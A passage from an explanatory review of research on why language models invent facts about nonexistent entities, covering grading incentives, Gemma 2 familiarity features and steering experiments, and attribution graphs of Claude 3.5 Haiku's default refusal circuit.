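| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A company that judged models by accuracy alone would reject the check, although it reduced errors in all four models. Telling the models the penalty for an error wasn't enough to make them cautious. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, every model without the check scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat the same false package name when asked again, so the check can miss a false name because both answers agree.

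This experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a company from adopting one remedy, but not that they caused the fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data and methods. This is likely, but they didn't train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. SimpleQA's questions all have answers, so a model can learn from tests like it that a question deserves an answer, but those tests don't show how the model then responds to a question about a made-up name such as the Reconciliation Office.

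### Incentives or architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, reject the grading explanation altogether. They argue that language models represent relations between words, not things in the world. Where the training text is thin, a model detects only that the next words are harder to predict, not that information is missing, and it fills the gap with whatever reads coherently. Rewarding abstention would teach it to write "I don't know" in contexts that resemble earlier examples, but it still couldn't tell when that answer was appropriate.

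Their evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. But a check like this would stop false answers whatever caused them, so the result doesn't show whether the cause is incentives or architecture.

The GPT-5-mini results are the best evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a model cannot tell when to abstain. When Kalai and colleagues added a sentence saying that errors carried no penalty, the same model abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%, but its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its performance on the questions it had already been answering stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the extra ones right, compared with 43% of the original ones. So it had mostly been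 abstaining where it would have been wrong. It was fairly good at choosing when to abstain, whether or not that counts as self-knowledge.

The inequality about writing and judging holds for any system that fits its probabilities to text, whatever its design, so blaming the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, also seems too narrow. But Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a weak signal doesn't show whether a thing is obscure or nonexistent.

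Another challenge to the statistical account is that models sometimes get things wrong even when they have the relevant knowledge. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight setups of leading models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the cases where a model got the answer wrong, it answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association from pretraining, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, can outweigh the details in the question.

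All the scientists were real, but GPT-OSS 20B was similarly inconsistent about made-up names on PhantomBench. It usually rejected the names when asked whether they existed, but gave locations for most of them when the question assumed they did. The singleton rate can't explain this difference, because the names are equally absent from the training text in both cases. A more likely explanation is that next-word prediction favours accepting what a question assumes.

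## How Gemma 2 marks names it does and does not recognise

The inconsistent answers from GPT-OSS 20B suggest that a model can describe something even when it has some internal sign that the name is unfamiliar. Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and two colleagues looked for such a sign in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they describe two directions in the model's internal vectors. One is active on names the model can recall facts about, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the other on names it can't, such as the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". When they added enough of the second direction, the model declined to answer nearly every question.

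Later experiments confirm that both directions track familiarity, but cast doubt on whether the model normally relies on them when it answers or abstains.

### Splitting a vector into features

At each token position, Gemma 2 2B, the version with about 2 billion parameters, carries a vector of 2,304 numbers through 26 layers. One of these numbers rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each property of the text over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger stock. It works out how active each direction is, then adds up the active ones:

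$$a(x)=\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x)=a(x)\,W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector and $a(x)$ is the list of activations. The autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, or *feature*.

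Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Researchers don't choose which features the autoencoder learns, so they have to work out what a feature means from the texts on which it is active. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2.

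Because the vector is roughly a sum of features, adding more of one feature's direction amounts to turning that feature up. This is *steering*:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\alpha$ is the strength. Steering matters because a feature can be active on every unfamiliar name and still have no effect on the answer.

### Finding the two features

To find features that track familiarity, the researchers first tested which names the model recognised. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences about their attributes, such as a song's artist or a film's director. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with exactly one correct answer, since that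 could be luck.

The labels are imperfect, as the paper acknowledges. A model might guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a song but not the facts tested. But the labels only had to be good enough to reveal features that behave differently on the two groups.

For every feature, the researchers then measured how often it was active on the last token of a name. For type $t$ (players, films, songs or cities), let $f_j^{\text{unknown},t}$ be the share of unknown names on which feature $j$ is active, and $f_j^{\text{known},t}$ the share of known names. The separation score for unknown names is

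$$s_j^{\text{unknown},t}=f_j^{\text{unknown},t}-f_j^{\text{known},t}$$

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown songs and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. The score for known names is the same difference with the sign reversed. (The separation scores quoted earlier for Brzezinka's Polish models are a different measure, called AUROC, in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

A high score on songs alone could come from a feature for, say, odd song titles, which would be useless for cities. So the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature for which this minimum was highest:

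$$\text{unknown-entity feature}=\arg\max_j\;\min_t\; s_j^{\text{unknown},t}$$

Suppose one feature scores 0.9 on songs but 0.05 on cities, while another scores 0.5 on all four types. The first might rank higher by average score if it also did well on films and players, but the second ranks higher by minimum score. The researchers also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens, because these probably respond to something other than names.

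The best features were in the middle layers. Scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The chosen known-entity feature is in layer 13 and the unknown-entity feature in layer 15. Besides "Turquoise Submarine", the unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men" (the real film is *12 Angry Men*) and on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

The "Turquoise Submarine" example is encouraging because the name resembles "Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office". Each is a real name with part of it changed, made up entirely of ordinary words. But Beatles songs are far better documented than local offices, and none of the four types covers agencies, laws or procedures.

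The predictability of words explains little of the features' behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues tested this because a known name can be easier to predict than an unknown one. For example, "Submarine" is more predictable after "The Beatles song Yellow" than after "The Beatles song Turquoise". They compared the features' activations on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given each token. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature, although tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature tended to be somewhat less probable.

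### Turning abstention up and down

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which does not tend to decline questions. For the main test, the researchers used the chat version. Google had included examples that encourage refusals in that version's post-training to reduce hallucinations.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown entities and counted an answer as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase from a list about lacking information. They then steered the model by adding the chosen direction to its activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When they increased the unknown-entity feature this way, the model abstained almost 100% of the time for all four types of entity. It even declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

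One example shows the effect of increasing the steering strength. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it didn't recognise. At a strength of 100, it gave Germany. At 200 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and by 1,100 it was associating a "Leo Barnhart" with baseball. Too much steering therefore damages the output and can bring back invented details.

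The researchers also tested what happens without the direction. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write anything along the unit vector $d$:

$$W^{\text{new}}=W-W d^{\top}d$$

The edited model abstained much less often. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, but it could still produce a fabrication. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but with the feature turned up, it answered as if he did.

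These results suggest that post-training didn't have to teach the model to recognise unfamiliar names, because a direction that the base model already used could control a behaviour that only the chat model had learned. If so, pretraining already provides part of what a developer needs to make a model abstain when it should, and the developer still has to connect that recognition to the model's answers.

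### Fewer facts reach the answer

The two features also affect how the model retrieves facts. A transformer moves information between token positions through *attention heads*, each of which computes how much to read from every earlier position. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads move attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For the real song "Boombastic", two of these later heads made words such as "Jamaican" and "reggae" more likely.

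Ferrando and colleagues located the heads by *activation patching*. They ran the model on a prompt with an unknown name, replaced one internal vector or head output with its counterpart from a prompt with a known name, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known name's answer. The heads with a large effect attended much more to known names than to unknown ones.

When the researchers steered the model by adding the unknown-entity feature at the last token of a known name, the later heads also attended less to that name. Adding the known-entity feature to unknown names had the opposite effect. So if the unknown-entity feature were added to "Yellow Submarine", those heads would carry less information about the song to the end of the prompt.

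The researchers compared each feature with ten random ones to rule out that any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity feature had a larger effect than only one of the ten, though the second-best had a larger effect than nine.

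This explains why facts fail to arrive better than it explains why the model abstains. The unsteered model had no facts about Leo Barnhorst but still gave Berlin as the birthplace. An invented name has no stored facts for the heads to carry, so reading less from the name can't fully explain why the model abstains instead of inventing a birthplace. Something else must make "I couldn't find any information" more likely than a plausible guess.

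### Unfamiliar or nonexistent?

Ferrando and colleagues selected the features using only names from Wikidata, so the "unknown" names were real things the model had failed to recall. This method could only identify features that detect unfamiliarity. One such feature is also active on "Turquoise Submarine", which shows only that invented names can be unfamiliar too.

The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The songs are real, but the models should have no information about them. The table gives the percentage of titles on which each feature was active.

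| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6 | 22 | 13.4 |
| Unknown-entity | 53 | 55 | 76 |

The feature is therefore often active on things that exist. It is also inactive on nearly half of these titles in both Gemma models. Many songs share ordinary titles with earlier songs, so the models may have recognised some of the titles, and a few of the songs may have been in the training data after all. An agency name built from "Benefits", "Reconciliation" and "Office" might leave the feature inactive in the same way, but these studies did not test one.

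Other studies of the same model found more accurate signals, which again tracked familiarity. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, though this is less impressive because names such as "Norlandia" are obviously made up. The output of a single attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

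Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions of the form "Are you sure you know the song 'Turquoise Submarine'? Answer yes or no." For unknown names, the model gave "Yes" a higher score than "No". Turning up the unknown-entity feature on known names made "Yes" slightly less likely, and turning up the known-entity feature on unknown names made it slightly more likely. A user who checks a suspicious name by asking the model whether it is sure may therefore get a false "Yes", even if one of the model's internal features marks the name as unfamiliar.

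### A different feature for uncertainty

A model can recognise a name and still answer incorrectly. Brzezinka found that even the smallest Polish model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated famous athletes from fabricated ones almost perfectly. Yet it didn't get every answer right for any of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model got every answer right for 19 of them.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers. They used the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2, and excluded every question it declined to answer. At the last token before the answer began, they compared each feature's average activation for correct and incorrect answers, allowing for how much the activations varied. As before, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the types was highest. They left out players this time because the model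 declined nearly all questions about them.

The feature they found is active on phrases such as "under investigation", "TBA" and "not disclosed", which suggests that it represents missing information in general. On new questions, its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.732. That is well above chance but too weak for a user to rely on, since the feature ranks a correct and an incorrect answer in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. It could still catch some attribute errors that the unknown-entity feature misses, because it doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the name.

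### Does the model normally use the feature?

In the main experiment, the researchers added the direction at steering strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the vector they added it to. An edit that large can affect parts of the model that the feature never affects at its ordinary values. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) checked the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

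Che and Li first repeated the original tests. On 800 held-out names, the known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745, so both tracked familiarity, though the second did so rather loosely. Steering at a strength of 400 raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original marking rule, which searched for stock phrases, would have put the steered figure at 92.3%. Che and Li's stricter rule counted any response with substantive content as an answer, even if it also expressed doubt. A response that disclaimed knowledge and then named a birthplace could therefore count as an abstention under the original rule but not under theirs.

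Next, Che and Li measured how active the feature normally is. On the unknown names in their experiment, its median score was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7. The published steering pushed it to about 118. When they set the feature to 15.5, a high but natural value, at the last token of the name, abstention rose only from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could be chance. At 118, abstention rose to 49.0%.

Even this extreme value added only 12 percentage points, compared with 46 for the published method. The main difference is that the published method also steers the tokens after the name, so much of its effect probably comes from pushing the model towards abstention just before it answers, after it has read the name. The Leo Barnhorst example is consistent with this. The model still answered at a strength of 100 and abstained only at 200, although by Che and Li's measurements a strength of 100 already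 raises the feature by about 28, roughly to the top of its natural range.

This criticism applies less to the attention experiments, which used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models. That is high for the feature, but not far outside the range that real names produce.

A fairer test uses values from real prompts. Che and Li paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained on the unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. They copied a feature's value from one question in each pair to the other and measured how much of that difference moved with it. They did the same with a broader familiarity direction, which is the average vector for unknown names minus the average for known ones. They also tested a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B with 400 pairs. The table shows the percentage of the difference in abstention that moved in each test.

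| What they copied | Gained when a known name gets the unknown name's value | Lost when an unknown name gets the known name's value |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12 | 7 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5 | 20 |
| Broader direction, Gemma | 27 | 61 |
| Broader direction, Llama | 89 | 7 |

The four effects measured for the two published features were so small that all of them could be zero. In the Gemma pairs, the 12% amounts to a net change of five answers out of 148. The broader directions had much larger effects, but the two models showed opposite patterns. In Llama, giving a familiar name an unfamiliar name's value was almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing that value from an unfamiliar name had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma, removing the value had a larger effect than adding it.

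Another experiment used real things that have both a common and a rare name. For example, the model answered questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately when they used its full name than when they used the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Che and Li recovered almost all of this gain by copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one, but none of it by copying only the known-entity feature. So the information that helps the model recall facts is in the vector, but this feature doesn't carry it by itself.

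This doesn't fully explain away the earlier result from Ferrando and colleagues. They removed the direction at every layer and position, whereas Che and Li changed the features at one token. In a separate check on a direction for refusing instructions, Che and Li reduced refusals by 5 or 6 percentage points when they edited one token and by 45 points when they removed the direction everywhere. The unknown-entity direction may likewise act over several tokens. But removing it everywhere could also disturb other computations that use it, so the original experiment doesn't show that the result came from changing how the model recognises names.

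### The first words of an abstention

The stricter marking matters because steering can change how an answer begins without changing the rest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, beyond what the wording of the question could predict. Pushing the vector along one direction made every answer start like a refusal. In Qwen, only about a third of those answers were refusals, and the rest went back to supplying content. Forcing the model to start with the opening words of a refusal worked just as well.

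A push larger than the vector itself turned 87% of Gemma's answers into full refusals, but a smaller push did so for only 30% to 40%. In Qwen, the opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it. If a reply apologises but still gives a street address for the Reconciliation Office, it is hardly better for the person asking than the address alone.

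### Other models

Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in the two larger models they tested, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Turning up the unknown-entity feature increased abstention in both, but less than in the 2B model. Llama already abstained on most questions about unknown names, which left little room for an increase. Turning up Llama's known-entity feature didn't reduce abstention.

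A replication on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a worse outcome. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar feature in the model's middle layers, with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it didn't improve the model's choice of when to abstain. Switching off 200 features at once had a clear effect compared with switching off 200 random ones, but the effect was harmful, which a count of changed answers alone would not have shown. Incorrect answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

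Galeone and colleagues also failed to steer the model with a feature that detected invented names. The feature was active on 88% of their fake entities and none of the real ones, but turning it up by a factor of up to 50 had no effect on refusals. It came from layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, a later layer than Ferrando's study used, so this isn't a direct replication. The directions that detected invented names were nearly perpendicular to the direction that produced refusals. In one case, steering towards "invented" made the model fabricate more.

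Some attempts succeeded. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder built a separate set of prompts about unknown entities and found directions that changed the model's behaviour with little disruption. The strongest result is from Brzezinka, who computed a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B from the difference between famous athletes and obscure or fabricated ones. Steering away from familiarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards it cut refusals about the obscure or fabricated ones from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them.

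At the strengths that produced these results, Brzezinka's edits were about 39% and 13% of the vector's length, while Ferrando's were 200%. Edits of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. But Brzezinka steered at every token of the reply, and computed and tested the direction on the same athletes, 42 in each group. The experiment therefore shows that a familiarity direction can control abstention in this model, but not that it normally does.

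### Other languages

All of Ferrando's prompts were in English, but many people ask about public services in other languages. The evidence for those languages is mostly about detecting familiarity. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports that, in several languages, the middle to upper-middle layers carry a signal that separates known from unknown questions. The signals differ between languages in a simple, linear way, so the ability to separate these questions could be transferred from one language to another without retraining the model.

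Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions about real and fabricated names, then replaced the Polish words around each name with English ones. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their accuracy. When the test also used names the probes hadn't seen, probes for the Bielik models kept 98% to 100%, but those for the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%. The names stayed the same, so this doesn't show what happens when an agency has one name in Polish and another in English.

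*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested steering in English and Arabic using transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate part of a layer's computation. Without steering, the base model gave "basketball" a 3.4% probability as the sport of the fictional Michael Batkin. Doubling the strength of thousands of features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin raised that probability to 12.5% and made "basketball" the top prediction. In Arabic, the same kind of boost helped only at half that strength, and the full boost ruined the prediction.

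The post presents this as evidence that recognition features are enough to cause hallucination. But features that are active for Jordan and not for Batkin probably include some for basketball itself, so the experiment may have supplied the answer along with the recognition. The post's control also supports this doubt. Switching off 106 features that were active for three known people and for none of the unknown names reduced the prediction for Jordan by less than switching off a larger set of random features did.

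### Recognition without abstention

Some models have this signal but never abstain. Brzezinka took 1,600 answers from the largest model in each of four families and found no refusals from Bielik, Qwen3 or PLLuM, another Polish family. Probes could still separate real from fabricated names in all of them, with AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.934. Only Gemma-4 refused, in 52% to 64% of answers about real people but 3% of those about real cities.

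A difference that large suggests that Gemma-4 learned in post-training to be careful about biographies, whether or not it recognises the name. A model with the same habit might decline to describe an obscure official but readily describe the invented office where she works. To abstain at the right time, a model therefore needs a link between recognising a name and deciding whether to answer. Researchers at Anthropic have traced such a link in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default refusal.

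## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer about a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Michael Batkin is fictitious. When a user's message to the assistant asked which sport he plays, the model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a "definitive record" of a sports figure with that name.

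Pickleball was a reasonable continuation, because a sentence that starts like this almost always ends with a sport. The apology comes from post-training, which taught the model not to guess when it acts as the assistant. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps inside the model that lead to the apology.

### What an attribution graph shows

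An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the internal steps that lead a model to one particular output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to make one in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it imitates part of the model's computation, so it can show how one feature leads to another. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

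On a given prompt, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$ on this prompt. Feature $t$ becomes active if $h_t$ is above a threshold. If $w_{s\to t}$ is negative, feature $s$ suppresses feature $t$. The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

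Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers discard those that matter least to the output and manually group features with related meanings.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

For the Batkin question, Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the first token of the reply, the "I" of "I apologize". Features related to sports made the name of a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and made an apology more likely. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

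Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so the model leans towards declining any question. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens this tendency. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate that group, and so does a general feature for first names, which suggests that the model treats any personal name as unfamiliar by default.

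When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which resemble the known-entity feature in Gemma 2. Together they suppressed the "can't answer" features to a tenth or less of their level on the Batkin question, and the model answered "Basketball".

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the features for assistant conversations add 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, the features for an unknown name add 2, and the features for a known answer subtract 6. The total is 5 for Batkin, so the feature is active, and −3 for Jordan, so it is off. The model doesn't need evidence that Batkin is fictitious, because it declines by default and nothing in the question cancels that default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this default counter-intuitive, since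 pretraining teaches a model to always guess the next word.

### Turning the features up and down

A graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from the model's own, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the features' activity in the model itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the strength of each change as a multiple of the features' baseline activity. A negative multiple pushes their activity below zero. The table shows the most likely openings of the reply.

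| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I" (apology) 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
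| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | "I" 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | Basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin question switched off the model's apology and made it name a sport, usually chess. Chess was already the model's best guess before any intervention, though Lindsey and colleagues call the choice seemingly random. It had a probability of 0.01% and was the only sport among the five most likely first words.

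The Jordan results fit the circuit less well. Turning up the "unknown name" features left the probability of "basketball" at 99%, and the researchers couldn't get the model to apologize this way before the intervention broke it. Yet pushing the same features below zero on the Batkin question made the model answer. Che and Li found a similar imbalance with a broad familiarity direction in Gemma 2, where removing the signal of unfamiliarity had a larger effect than adding it.

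The interventions were also very strong, like the published steering in Gemma 2. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried each intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths were high compared with the features' activity on the original questions, and conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write

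The model gave wrong answers about Batkin only after the researchers intervened, but it made a similar mistake on its own. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous, but Karpathy wasn't one of its authors. Both he and the paper exist, so this was an attribute error.

When the question was about Josh Batson, a real researcher who co-wrote the study, the model apologised and said it had no reliable information about a specific paper. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active, as they had been for the fictitious sportsman Batkin, and the "known answer" features were not, so the model defaulted to declining.

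On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this suppressed the apology, even though the model didn't know the answer. When they pushed these features far enough below zero, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to name a paper. It still described Karpathy as the author of numerous influential papers, so the intervention stopped the guess without removing everything the model associated with his name.

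Recognising a name can therefore switch off the model's caution without supplying the fact requested. Almost any text that would make Jordan's name familiar also mentions basketball, but text about Karpathy can make his name familiar without listing his papers. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess based on the names in the question.

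Anthropic describes such errors as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit Karpathy, because the model had evidently connected him with deep learning. It may even have had information about one of his papers. A longer version of the reply, printed with the intervention results, says that others were the ImageNet paper's main authors, then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write.

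If the model could retrieve a correct title, missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. A strong association between deep learning and the ImageNet paper could have outweighed the correct answer, as Hu and colleagues suggest happened with their questions about scientists. Fame alone probably wasn't the cause, because in every setup they tested, Hu and colleagues found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one GPT setup, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others.

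Errors of this kind also seem harder to prevent with training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model knows about the subject from those that don't. After the researchers trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced the first kind, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. They attribute this to the model's internal vectors, which vary too much from subject to subject to form a consistent pattern that the model could learn.

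### Batson's imaginary book

The Karpathy answer was an attribute error, but the same circuit can also produce an invented entity. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the "known answer" features to five times their baseline activity on the Batson question, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times baseline, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work about ethical decision-making in business.

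The model produced that title without being asked for one, apparently by combining the surname in the question with a common word for a book or theory. The "can't answer" features still had about 10% of their reference activity at the lower strength and none at the higher strength. Weakening the default produced a vague description, and removing it produced a specific title. However, an intervention of this size doesn't show that the model invents titles this way in ordinary use.

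### Would a made-up office get through?

Lindsey and colleagues traced questions about people, so it is uncertain what the circuit would do with the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office. The familiar words might have the same effect as Karpathy's name. "Austin" and "Benefits" might activate features for things the model knows about, and these might activate the "known answer" features. The model would then describe the office because it had recognised the city and the subject.

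The Batkin question is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. "Michael" is a very familiar name, and the "known answer" features reached 28% of their level on the Jordan question, but the model still declined, so one familiar word was not enough. The comparison is imperfect because "Batkin" is an unusual surname, whereas every word in the office's name is ordinary.

Claude 3.5 Haiku might also answer about the office because an office isn't a person. The "unknown name" features fire consistently on last names, which an office doesn't have. If these features stayed inactive, only the general tendency to decline would remain, and a weaker sign of recognition could cancel it. Gemma-4's answers fit this possibility, since it often refused questions about real people but rarely about real cities. But nobody has traced the "unknown name" features on an agency's name in Claude, so they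 may respond to more than last names.

Behavioural tests give the hypothesis some support. *HalluLens* includes questions about nonexistent businesses and events in real places, to test whether how common the place is makes a difference. It attributes the results to how close a question is to the edge of the model's knowledge, where models refuse less and hallucinate more. It also tested scrambled species names, and found that the Claude model was more likely to accept the plants and bacteria as real. Neither test examined the models' internal workings, so the familiar words may have encouraged an answer without suppressing any default.

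A model needs to recognise very little to add an official detail. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the name of a made-up organisation, the "National Digital Analytics Group", followed by a bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for their own first letters. An acronym follows from a name whether or not the organisation exists, so the model hadn't made a mistake. But calling the Reconciliation Office "the ABRO" would make an answer look more official, and the model could produce those letters from the words in the name alone.

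Whether a model invents an answer may depend as much on the question as on the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) examined questions about made-up subjects for 15 relations, such as the link between a person and a birthplace. A relation is linear if one fixed transformation turns the model's vector for any subject into something close to its vector for the answer. Models hallucinated more often on more linear relations. Across 60 model-relation pairs, the correlation stayed near 0.68 after controlling for the length of the name and the question. It also remained positive after controlling for how much the made-up subjects looked like real names.

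A model could therefore decline to say who runs the Reconciliation Office but readily name its city. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by asking the same question about a real field office, the Reconciliation Office and an office with a nonsense name. If the familiar words cause the model to answer, the "known answer" features should be more active for the Reconciliation Office than for the nonsense one, and suppressing them by a realistic amount should bring back the apology.

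### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The Batkin and Karpathy examples therefore show that this mechanism can operate in the model, but not how many of the model's errors come from it.

The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. They show what information moves from one token to another, but not why it moves. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found that a name's familiarity changes how strongly later attention heads attend to it. If the same happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these graphs would miss that part of the process.

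More awkwardly, attribution graphs normally include only active features. A model may fabricate an answer because a "can't answer" feature was inactive, and the graph wouldn't show that. Ameisen and colleagues got around this by comparing the Batkin and Jordan questions and including features active in either. An engineer investigating an invented helpline would have to find a similar question that the model had correctly declined, or already suspect which feature was inactive.

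Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is also guaranteed, because the researchers hold features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. By that standard, the sports the model named for Batkin are stronger evidence than the measured drop in the "can't answer" features.

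### Looking for the circuit in other models

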